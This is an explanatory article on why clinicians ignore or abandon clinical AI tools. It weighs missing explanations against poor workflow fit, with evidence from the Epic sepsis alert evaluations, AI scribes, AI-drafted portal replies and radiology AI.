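# Why clinicians stop using AI tools: missing explanations or poor fit with the work?

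## What does it mean for clinicians to abandon an AI tool, and what could cause it?

A clinical AI tool is software that uses a statistical or machine-learning model to give a clinician a prediction, a finding, a recommendation or a draft. Some mark suspicious spots on a scan, some write up the notes of a visit, and many run inside the electronic health record, where they estimate the risk that a patient is getting worse. Often, after a hospital installs such a tool, clinicians ignore it, they use it less over time, or the hospital switches it off. The two main explanations are that clinicians dismiss results whose reasons they cannot see, and that false alarms, bad timing, extra work and weak incentives discourage them from using the tools.

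A nurse might open a patient's chart to enter a blood pressure and find it covered by a warning that the patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. She closes the warning and enters the blood pressure. She could have done so for several reasons that a log of her clicks would not distinguish: she couldn't see what triggered the warning, the last ten were wrong, she already knew because a doctor had ordered antibiotics an hour earlier, she had a sicker patient in the next room, or nothing in her job rewarded her for responding.

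Clinicians give most of these reasons when researchers ask. Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024), in *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, interviewed five nurses and five resident doctors in Chicago about the Epic Sepsis Model, the sepsis risk score in the Epic health record. These clinicians dismissed its alert when it conflicted with their own assessment, when a colleague was already evaluating the patient for sepsis, when they were not on the patient's main team, and when it interrupted urgent work. They also complained that the alert gave no clear reasons and that they could not reopen it once closed, which made it harder for nurses and doctors to discuss the patient. Most still viewed the tool favourably or neutrally, and the two who viewed it negatively both saw the alert several times a day.

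For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 15 hospital clinicians in Boston about pop-up alerts of every kind. The clinicians rarely thought sepsis alerts were accurate or told them anything new, and they were more likely to click through any alert when they had something pressing to do, such as writing admission orders. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of clinicians' views, lists a lack of transparency in the algorithms among the barriers, along with frequent false alarms and alert fatigue (responding less to alerts because they are numerous, repetitive or of little relevance).

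However, a clinician's stated reason does not establish the cause. A nurse might say in an interview that she closed an alert because it conflicted with her own assessment. She could give that reason whether the alert was false or she was wrong about the patient and might have changed her mind if she had seen the lab value behind the alert.

### Four outcomes

Clinicians may never start using a tool. Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, surveyed trainee doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital whose record system offered a "sepsis advisor", a screen for ordering tests and treatment. Of the 80 respondents who knew the sepsis alert that led to it, 9 had ever used the advisor. Another 17 did not know the advisor existed, so an explanation inside it could not have led them to use it.

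Clinicians can also abandon a tool by ignoring it while it keeps running. The team that maintains alerts at the Boston hospital meets monthly to review those with very low acceptance, usually 1% or less, and retires zero to two a month out of thousands. One member of that team told Khan and Schnipper that an alert clinicians accept even 20% of the time is a really good one. Clinicians also ignore tools that never interrupt them. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, watched radiologists work with AI in three departments of a large US hospital. In two of the three, the radiologists either regularly ignored the results or accepted them without much reflection.

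Use can also decline gradually. In *Beyond Adoption*, Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues (2017) followed seven people with cognitive impairment who had agreed to carry GPS trackers so that others could find them if they wandered. Three were still using the trackers at the end of the 18-month study.

Finally, the institution can switch a tool off. The University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021).

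Strictly defined, abandonment is a lasting fall in use after deployment, whether clinicians ignore the tool or the institution switches it off. The Pennsylvania advisor does not qualify because hardly anyone had started using it. A pause like Michigan's qualifies only if it lasts. An ignored alert is harder to classify, because telling whether clinicians gave up on it or never took it seriously requires usage figures from at least two dates.

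Such figures are scarce. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, found that 13 of 275 publications on health care AI reported any measure of workflow or of human response, such as how often clinicians accept or override an alert. The true count is probably somewhat higher, because they worked largely from titles and abstracts and well over half of the publications were reviews.

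Uptake is the share of opportunities to use a tool that clinicians take, so it can depend heavily on what counts as an opportunity. Greenhalgh and colleagues cite a 2013 Norwegian audit of telehealth (care at a distance), which found that 75% of hospitals had adopted it in principle, but fewer than 1% of outpatient consultations in the participating specialties used it. For alerts, the natural choice is to count each alert as an opportunity. In a children's intensive care unit described in *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, nurses completed 503 of the follow-up checks called for by 895 automated sepsis alerts, an uptake of 56%.

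High uptake doesn't prove that clinicians trust a tool, either. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* recounts how Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, drew blood from a patient after a sepsis alert she believed was wrong. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she said. The test came back negative, but a count of answered alerts would still include hers as a success. The hospital replied that it recommends such protocols but does not require them.

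### The NASSS framework

Greenhalgh and colleagues used six cases, including the GPS trackers, to build the best-known framework on this subject. It is called NASSS, for nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability, and it sorts the difficulties of a health technology into seven domains: the illness, the technology itself, its value (to the seller as well as to patients and services), the people who must adopt it, the organisation, the wider context of law, money and professional opinion, and how all of these adapt to each other over time. A difficulty in any domain can be simple, complicated (many parts, but manageable) or complex (unpredictable and hard to separate into parts). Programmes with complexity in several domains "rarely, if ever, became mainstreamed".

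None of the six cases was an AI alert, although one included a model that predicted hospital admissions, and the framework is a guide for discussion that doesn't weight causes. It is still a reason not to assume that missing explanations and poor fit with the work are the only possible causes. When staff in the six cases refused a technology, usability was only occasionally the reason. More often, they feared for their patients' safety or their own professional role.

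### Three meanings of opacity

People call a tool opaque for three largely unrelated reasons. The model may be too complex for even its developers to follow, as with deep learning systems that pass data through many layers of calculation. The tool may show a result without explaining it. Or the vendor may not disclose how it designed and tested the model.

The Epic Sepsis Model shows that a simple model can still produce alerts that clinicians cannot explain. Its first version is a penalised logistic regression, which in essence adds up weighted items of patient data and turns the total into a probability. Epic maintained that its customers have "complete transparency" into the model, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Yet the nurses and doctors in Chicago could not tell from the alert why it had fired. Even if a hospital's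 analysts had every coefficient on file, that would not help a nurse at the bedside understand the alert.

Lebovitz and colleagues make a similar distinction. They study what happens when a professional using a tool cannot find out the reasoning behind a specific result, and they treat this separately from the difficulty of judging a tool by its methods, training data and measured performance. The dispute about abandonment is mainly about the first problem, so from here on, opacity means the user's inability to see why the tool gave this result for this patient. An explanation is information provided with a result about what produced it, such as the patient data that most raised a risk score.

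### Measuring accuracy

The rival explanation starts with false alarms, and we need three measures to discuss them. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 200 patients have sepsis. A tool flags 40 patients, including 8 of the 10 with sepsis.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: 8 of 40, or 20%. The other 32 flags are false alarms.
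- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores flags and looks at the underlying scores. Pair each of the 10 patients who have sepsis with each of the 190 who do not, which makes 1,900 pairs. If the patient with sepsis has the higher score in 1,615 of them, the AUROC is 0.85. A coin toss would give 0.5.

Developers tend to advertise the AUROC, but nurses experience the positive predictive value, and a tool with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose only 5 of the 200 patients had sepsis. The same tool would catch 4 of them and raise about 33 false alarms, so its positive predictive value would drop to about 11% with sensitivity and AUROC unchanged. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports a value of 12% for the Epic model there, or about eight patients to examine for each case found. The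 hospital also chooses the score at which an alert fires. Lowering this threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms, without changing the AUROC.

None of the three measures shows whether an alert gave clinicians new information. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a model that appears accurate when researchers count predictions made after patients had already received tests or treatment for sepsis. By then, clinicians already suspect sepsis, so a correct alert raises the measured accuracy but gives the nurse nothing to do.

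### The causal question

The two accounts make different predictions about whether adding explanations to a tool, with the same accuracy and on the same ward, would increase its use. They also differ on whether use would rise more than if the hospital had left the results unexplained and reduced workflow friction instead. Workflow friction is the time, interruption and extra steps that the tool imposes, including results that reach the wrong person or come too late. Ideally, a hospital would randomly assign wards to the existing tool, added explanations, a changed workflow or both changes, and then measure use many months later. The delay matters because much research measures only advice-taking, which is how far a clinician's decision moves towards the tool's recommendation in a single case, and a doctor who takes good advice from a tool can still stop using it within months.

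Most of the evidence comes from studies with much weaker designs than that. The Pennsylvania survey happens to be more relevant than most. Its sepsis alert followed fixed rules, so it was not an AI tool as defined here, but it did display the criteria that had triggered it. Of the 80 trainees who knew the alert, 62 found it unhelpful. Among the 67 who faulted the alert or the advisor, 50 objected that the tools fired for patients who were not septic, 46 that the patient was already on treatment, 45 that alerts came too often, and 34 that opening a chart was the wrong time for an alert. Of these 67, 59 agreed with a plan to inactivate the alert temporarily. Showing the reasons for an alert is therefore not enough to make clinicians value it. It is unclear whether showing them helps at all, because no trainee was given a version without the criteria, and only 92 of the 673 invited trainees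 responded.

The suspected causes also tend to occur together. UC Davis Health spent about a year testing BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs and sent alerts. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Beebe, who worked with it too, complains of opacity, calling the alerts vague, and recalls that nurses noticed the really sick patients faster than the device did. The hospital said it dropped the sensor because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Clearer alerts might have won over some nurses, but clarity would not have made the device detect sick patients sooner.

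The causes also affect how much each one matters, which is why the ideal experiment needs wards that get both changes. Suppose a nurse spends three minutes checking each patient flagged by the tool with 40 flags, 32 of them false. An explanation that takes 20 seconds to read adds about 13 minutes of work across the 40 flags. If it lets her rule out half of the false alarms in one minute instead of three, it saves 32 minutes, for a net saving of about 19. But a nurse who is busy with something urgent and closes every alert within two seconds will not read the explanation, so it saves her nothing until the hospital moves the alert to a better moment. At the same accuracy, a false alarm that blocks the screen during an emergency is also much more disruptive than a coloured flag in the chart, which takes only a glance. Even a correct alert can be disruptive when staff are short, as Wong and colleagues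 note about the first wave of COVID-19.

Explanations can also lower measured use, even when they work as intended. A nurse who sees that an alert is based on a fast heart rate, in a patient who has just walked back from the bathroom, will dismiss it sooner and with better reason, which lowers uptake.

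## How much are clinical AI tools used once they are installed?

An estimated 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI in 2025, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The estimate is based on 2,203 hospitals that answered a survey between April and October 2025, weighted to represent the whole country. Of all hospitals, 73% used AI to write up visits, 70% to predict risks such as sepsis in inpatients, 55% to help interpret images and 42% to draft messages to patients.

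These are percentages of hospitals. One person answered for each hospital, and a hospital counted as a user whether its clinicians used the tool at every visit or hardly ever.

Insurance claims record AI use patient by patient, but they cover only a small part of the field. In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues searched the claims of 15,994,063 insured US adults for AI software with its own billing code. Between 2018 and 2023, doctors and hospitals billed for it 14,133 times, for 8,272 people, or about 1 in 1,900. Yearly use grew from 335 to 6,939. Three quarters of the total was for one type of analysis, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. The claims largely miss tools that hospitals run inside the health record and don't bill for separately. The 1 in 1,900 figure also doesn't measure uptake, because most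 of those adults never needed a heart scan.

System logs can measure uptake, and the best ones come from tools that write.

### Notes

An ambient scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a note, which the clinician corrects and signs. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) covers the introduction of an ambient scribe in 14 emergency departments of a Virginia health system. Between May 2024 and June 2025, 166 of 329 clinicians used it. They wrote 26,583 of 315,242 notes with it, which is 8.4% (the published figure is 8.6%). The median user wrote 16% of their notes with it, and nobody used it for every note.

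The 8.4% understates uptake among clinicians who had the tool, because only 31 had access before March 2025. For most of the study period, most of the notes in the denominator came from clinicians without access. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. It reports 42,610 visits with at least one AI note, which is more than 26,583 notes could cover. "Under a tenth" is therefore a rough figure for the rollout period and a poor guide to how much clinicians use the tool once they all have it.

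In February and March 2026, about a year after the general rollout, 202 of 414 clinicians were active users and only 20 counted as dropouts. Roughly half of the clinicians still weren't using the scribe, mostly because they had never started rather than because they had given it up. Those who stayed used it much more than the first users had, and 77% of active users wrote more than 40% of their notes with it. One sentence in the paper applies that 77% to all 414 clinicians, but the correct share is about 38%.

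Figures from other health systems are similar. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* describes an academic health system that gave everyone access at once. By the end of the study, about half of those with access had tried the scribe, and they used it for 20.1% of all visit notes. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* covers 11.6 million outpatient visits between September 2024 and December 2025. Clinicians used the scribe in 20.2% of them, and the monthly share rose from 2.7% to about 31% as the number of users grew from 45 to about 4,400. With so many people joining, overall use could keep rising even if a fair number of early users had stopped.

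Use also varies widely among clinicians, which averages don't show. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* includes a survey of 264 clinicians six weeks into a pilot at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. By their own estimate, 35% used the draft notes for less than a quarter of visits and 31% for at least three quarters.

Total usage figures can be misleading without a denominator. *Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of AI scribes, cites a health system where over 7,000 physicians used scribes in more than 2.5 million visits over 14 months. That is about 26 visits per physician per month, or little more than one per working day.

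### Replies to patients

Many US health systems have added an AI tool that drafts replies to the large numbers of messages patients send their clinicians through online portals. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, analysed the logs of 75 staff at a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. When the system showed them a draft, they started from it 19.4% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined the instructions it gave the model.

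The system drafted a reply to every message, but staff never answered 80% of them, so they had to look past a lot of unneeded text. Staff took a median of 331 seconds to reply when they started from a draft, compared with 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch. They could easily lose that 24-second saving by reading drafts they then rejected.

Uptake in other pilots ranged from 12% to 58%. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists live trials with uptakes of 12% and 20%, and a third in which use rose from 17.5% at first to 35.8% at follow-up, after nurses had joined the physicians. In that trial, better instructions to the model reduced "thumbs down" ratings without changing use, and clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and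 Reducing Burnout* (2025) reports average use of 38% in a pilot with 323 staff in 13 specialties. Clinicians used 43% of drafts and saved about 3 seconds a message, so time saved is unlikely to be why they used them.

The 58% figure comes from a Dutch hospital studied in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. It measures how often clinicians chose the AI draft as a template. Uptake was 43% if we count only replies that kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. Reading took up the time clinicians saved on writing.

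Most of these pilots ran in 2023 and 2024 on GPT-4, which is several generations old. Newer models write better drafts, and uptake may well be higher today. Still, a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, presented in 2026, found that drafts can add editing work (summarised in C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing*).

### What hidden reasons cannot explain

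AI-drafted notes and replies help test whether opacity is why clinicians stop using AI tools, because a clinician can check them directly. If an AI scribe writes that a patient's chest pain began on Tuesday, the doctor who was in the room knows whether the patient said so, and can correct the note without knowing how the model produced it. But she can't tell whether a sepsis score of 7 is right just by looking at it.

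Across whole workforces, clinicians generally don't use AI tools for most of their notes and messages, even though hidden reasoning isn't a concern there. If opacity were the main reason clinicians ignore AI tools, they should use these tools more. Uptake is often as low for these tools as for risk scores, so low uptake of a risk score is weak evidence that its hidden reasoning puts clinicians off. Opacity may still reduce the use of risk scores further.

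Some clinicians in the academic health system said they had never tried the scribe because they had an Android phone, hadn't heard of the tool, had no time to set it up or were reluctant to use AI for their notes. Others said they used it little or stopped because editing a draft took longer than writing notes their usual way, because the drafts were wordy or wrong, or because the scribe didn't let them copy text forward from earlier notes, as they normally did. Some thought it unsuitable for patients with many complex problems.

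Logs partly support the complaint about editing. In the emergency departments, clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI note, but their median editing time was 19.2 minutes, against 18.4 for ordinary notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kashiouris and colleagues measured only the work done after a first draft existed, so the scribe may still have saved time earlier. They suggest, without data to test it, that clinicians reserved the scribe for patients who could tell a clear story and skipped it for resuscitations, interrupted conversations and short visits where logging in took longer than typing.

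### Radiology

Logs of individual use are harder to find in radiology, because a radiologist may glance at an AI result without leaving a record. Paalvast, Sevenster and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology AI Lab*, note that evaluations usually happen after the fact and miss how radiologists interact with the tool as they work, so they built a laboratory with eye-tracking to measure that interaction. Most other figures come from asking people.

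Reported use varies widely. In *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, which covered chest X-ray software at one hospital, 83% of radiologists but only 46% of other clinicians said they referred to the software's results. A 2024 survey of 232 radiologists in Lombardy, cited in *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap*, found that 36% used AI daily and 39% did not. Among users, 27% called it ineffective.

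*Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* (Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues, 2026) examined a tool that marks suspected fractures on X-rays in two Danish emergency departments. Of the 56 staff who answered the survey, 38 read X-rays every day but only 17 used the tool every day. Even so, 46 preferred having it, and 38 trusted it to detect fractures correctly. When asked why they sometimes did without it, 21 cited the delay, 14 cited a lack of trust in the result, and 5 cited confidence in their own diagnosis.

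The marked image did arrive late, 6 to 23 minutes after the original. If a clinician already had the X-ray open, she had to close and reopen it to see the marked version. By then she might have treated the patient or asked a senior colleague. An explanation would not have helped her, because she did not yet have a result. It might have helped some of the 14 who lacked trust, although the survey doesn't establish whether they distrusted the tool because they couldn't see its reasons or because they had seen it make mistakes.

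Radiology also has one of the few counts of AI tools that institutions stopped using. For *Clinical use of artificial intelligence products for radiology in the Netherlands* (2023), van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues surveyed Dutch radiology departments each spring from 2020 to 2022. Over that period, the number of AI installations rose from 19 to 68. In 2022, six departments reported discontinuing seven products, which van Leeuwen and colleagues attribute to lack of budget or disappointing experience. That year, 70% of the 33 departments that replied used AI, or 33% of all 69 Dutch hospital organisations, assuming those that didn't reply used none.

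### General-purpose chatbots

Clinicians can choose what to do with a general chatbot, so their choices suggest which tasks they find it useful for. Souaid, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, offered ChatGPT Enterprise to hospital doctors and other clinicians at the Mayo Clinic in January and February 2026. Early on, 11 of 20 respondents mentioned using it for clinical reasoning. By the end, 5 of 17 did, and 8 mentioned documentation and summarising, which was then the most common use. The median number of prompts per working day was 2.0 in the first survey and 1.5 in the second.

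These surveys are weaker evidence than the logs. Clinicians reported their own use anonymously, and different people may have answered each time. With groups this small, the fall from 11 of 20 to 5 of 17 could be due to chance. The results do agree with *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, a 2025 survey at a large academic centre, in which 25 of 36 hospital doctors who used AI said they never or rarely used it to list possible diagnoses.

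If the shift is real, it gives some support to the opacity account. A doctor can check a summary against the chart, but a suggested diagnosis takes more work to verify. Half of the Mayo clinicians in the first survey worried about invented facts, inaccuracies or weak sourcing, and several said that for high-stakes questions they preferred tools that link to the evidence. However, these clinicians were asking for sources they could check, which is different from an explanation of how the model reached its answer. Souaid and colleagues offer a simpler interpretation, that clinicians tried many uses and settled on those that were fast, helpful and low-risk.

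### From output to action

Uptake figures for different tools are hard to compare, partly because researchers count at different stages. For a tool to change a patient's care, its alert has to fire and reach someone who can act on it in time, and that person has to open it, agree with it and act on it. Some alerts drop out at each of these five stages.

Here is an invented example.

| Stage | Alerts remaining | Share of the previous stage |
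|---|---|---|
| Fired | 1,000 | |
| Shown to the right person | 600 | 60% |
| Opened | 300 | 50% |
| Agreed with | 120 | 40% |
| Acted on | 60 | 50% |

A hospital could truthfully report this tool's uptake as 6% (the share of all fired alerts that clinicians acted on), 20% (the share of opened alerts that they acted on) or 50% (the share of displayed alerts that they opened).

Suppose the hospital adds an explanation to each alert, and agreement among opened alerts rises from 40% to 60%. Clinicians now agree with 180 of the 300 alerts they open and act on half of those, so they take 90 actions instead of 60. Suppose instead that the hospital leaves the alerts unexplained but shows them at a better moment, and clinicians open 75% of them instead of 50%. They then open 450, agree with 180 and again act on 90. The two changes have the same effect because the rates are multiplied together and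 each change raises one of them by half. Doing both would give 135 actions.

An explanation inside an alert can help only if someone opens the alert, and in this example clinicians never open 700 of the 1,000. Even if a perfect explanation made them agree with all 300 alerts they opened, they would act on half of those, or 150.

In this example, getting clinicians to open more alerts could achieve less than getting them to agree with more. If they opened all 600 alerts they were shown, they would agree with 240 and act on 120. Agreement has more room to improve because it is the weakest stage, which gives some support to the case for better explanations. But suppose clinicians opened only 10% of the alerts, as may happen on a ward where they have learned to click past them. They would open 60, agree with 24 and act on 12. Agreeing with every alert they opened would raise the number acted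 on to 30, while opening every alert would raise it to 120. So a hospital needs to know at which stage it is losing alerts before it chooses a remedy.

The arithmetic assumes that changing one rate doesn't affect the others, which is doubtful. Nurses may already open the alerts they think most likely to be right, so the extra alerts they open after a change of timing could be less convincing, which would lower agreement. A nurse who finds the explanations useful may also start opening more alerts. This is probably the most promising way for explanations to keep people using a tool, but an experiment that shows each clinician a few cases on one afternoon could not detect it.

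A good explanation also helps clinicians spot false alarms, so more agreement isn't always better. Clinicians in the example already agree with 120 of the 300 alerts they open, but if one alert in five is correct, they should agree with only about 60.

The stages help show where real tools lose users. The Danish fracture tool lost many at the second stage because its results came late or were hidden behind an open image. In the Virginia emergency departments, clinicians seem not to have started a recording most of the times they could have used the scribe. Of the 17,780 recordings they did start, 13,400 (75%) ended in a signed AI note.

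At the last stage, clinicians' compliance with the tools' advice ranged from 17% to 74% in the 20 randomised kidney-disease trials reviewed in *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Ismail, Sauriasari and colleagues, 2026). Most of these trials tested tools with fixed rules. The review attributes the shortfall to alert fatigue, lack of time and confusion about how the systems worked, which gives some support to both missing explanations and poor fit with the work as causes.

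Another problem with counting actions is that clinicians might have done the same thing without the tool. In one trial in that review, clinicians took the recommended action 49.9% of the time with the decision support and 34.6% without it. Attributing every action in the first group to the tool would make its effect look about three times as large as it was. The same caution applies to response rates for sepsis alerts.

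### Gaps in the record

Few studies follow use for more than a year. The Spanish scribe data cover 16 months and the emergency departments' follow-up extends about a year past the general rollout, but the New York message study lasted ten months and the Mayo pilot lasted two. Most of these studies were too short to detect abandonment. They can show that clinicians didn't take up a tool, or that early users were keen. Little is known about whether those users still use the tool in the third year, after the project team has moved on and the novelty has worn off.

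Failures are also less likely to be published. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that in 2024, 58% of hospitals with machine-learning tools evaluated or monitored them after installation. The rest would have had little to publish if clinicians had stopped using the tools. When use is measured, the team that installed the tool often does the measuring. Everyone who wrote the emergency-department study worked for the health system that had bought the scribe, and one of them ran the training. In the Dutch surveys, van Leeuwen and colleagues noticed that hospitals without AI tended to stop replying after the first year, and that the people who did reply were often early enthusiasts who led the projects. For these reasons, the typical installed tool probably gets less use than the published figures suggest.

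## What went wrong with the Epic sepsis alerts?

The Epic Sepsis Model is a partial exception to this shortage of evidence. Outside researchers have tested its accuracy at dozens of hospitals, although few of them recorded what clinicians did with the alerts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Its alerts have also had most of the faults that people blame when clinicians abandon AI tools, often all at once, so it is hard to say which fault was responsible.

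### How a score becomes an alert

Epic trained version 1 on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, as Owoyemi and colleagues note. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which means that training kept its weights small unless the data strongly supported large ones. It converts a weighted total of patient data, *t*, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−t). If a single new chart entry raises a patient's total from −3.5 to −2.5, the probability rises from about 3% to about 8%, which is enough to set off an alert at many hospitals.

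The Epic sepsis model scores patients from 0 to 100. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, a doctor who helped run several evaluations of the model, explains that the score is meant as the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan's alerts fired at a score of 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, 94 of every 100 patients with a score of 6 would not develop sepsis in that time. Hospitals choose such low thresholds because a missed case can be fatal.

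Aquino (2019) describes the Epic sepsis alert at Saint Louis University Hospital. The model recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes from vital signs, blood results, other illnesses, drugs, and any tubes or drips. A score of 6 in the emergency department, or 8 on a ward, triggered a pop-up warning that the patient was at risk. If the symptoms fitted sepsis, the clinician had to open a set of sepsis orders. The other possible responses were that the symptoms did not fit, that the patient needed further assessment, or that treatment was already under way. The hospital's previous alert, based on simple signs such as temperature and heart rate, had fired for nearly everyone, and staff were already tired of pop-ups when the Epic model arrived.

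It is less clear what the alert showed clinicians about why it fired. Epic does not publish the model's weights, though its customers can read how it developed the model. According to Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), clinicians can hover over the score to see which parameters the model takes into account. Epic's *Predictive DSI* (2025) describes visual aids and notification text that help users understand "the factors considered". Yet the Chicago clinicians whom Owoyemi and colleagues interviewed complained that they couldn't tell why the alert had fired. Both accounts could be true, because a list of the model's inputs is the same for every patient and doesn't show which of them raised a particular patient's score. Hospitals also configure their own alerts, and a nurse in a hurry may not hover over the score.

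### The Michigan study

In 2021, a University of Michigan team published the best-known test of the model. They compared its scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of these (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis and left 83% of the others unflagged. It would have raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations.

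For 1,000 admissions, those rates work out as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 23 of 181, or about 13%. The study's exact counts (843 of 6,971 alerts) give 12%, because the true rate of sepsis was slightly under 7%. Either way, about seven of every eight flagged patients did not have sepsis.

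This calculation counts each patient once, but a score that changes every 15 minutes can pass the threshold repeatedly. If staff had reassessed a patient each time, they would have needed to assess 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

The study also compared the model with ordinary care. The model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, but 60% of them still received antibiotics in time, meaning no later than three hours after sepsis began. Clinicians treated the other 680 or so late, along with 183 patients whom the model did flag. The model therefore flagged about a fifth of the patients who were treated late. To find those 183, staff would have had to assess 6,971 patients, or 38 for each one.

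The 6,971 alerts are those that would have fired, not pop-ups that nurses dismissed. The team left out hospitalisations in which the model could have alerted staff, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The team inferred its often-repeated conclusion that the model created "a large burden of alert fatigue" from the number of alerts, and did not measure whether anyone became less responsive to them.

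### Epic's objections

Epic and the Michigan team disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those that US health authorities use. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients. The choice of onset also affects how useful an alert is, because a model that learns to predict when clinicians act will tend to alert them at about that time, when they no longer need it.

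Epic also told Healthcare IT News that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses should have a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients in real time. That is fair, but Epic left out the 38 assessments for each of them. Its objection to the threshold is weaker, because Michigan used 6 for its alerts, and Kamran and colleagues report that Epic itself recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

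Raising the threshold delays the alerts, because a score takes time to climb. EHRIntelligence reports on a study in which thresholds of 8 to 10 reduced false alarms but missed more cases. Clinicians had already acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached those thresholds. A hospital could make the alerts less frequent, but the remaining ones would often reach a nurse after a doctor had started treatment.

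Some other hospitals had better results. Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, describes a randomised trial in an emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the warnings went to pharmacists as well as doctors and led to faster antibiotics. Kamran and colleagues, however, cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a company spokesperson says the good results came from hospitals that used the same model with different workflows. If that is right, the model was useful at some hospitals despite its poor accuracy at Michigan.

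### Alerts that came too late

Kamran and colleagues tested whether clinicians could learn anything from the model that they didn't already suspect. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a clinician may suspect sepsis.

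| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. Clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria in 85% of the sepsis cases, so the last row covers the period in which they most needed help. The AUROC fell furthest when the cut-off was the blood culture, a test that doctors tend to order when they strongly suspect sepsis. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so a doctor who ordered them could raise the score meant to alert her to sepsis.

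The fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 may exaggerate how much the Epic model copied clinicians. Earlier in a stay, the chart contains fewer results, which makes sepsis harder for any model to predict. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from information such as vital signs, nursing scores, age and past visits, without using clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If any model loses roughly 0.09 by predicting earlier, copying accounts for perhaps 0.06 of the Epic model's loss of 0.15. The cause hardly matters to a nurse, who gets no useful early warning either way.

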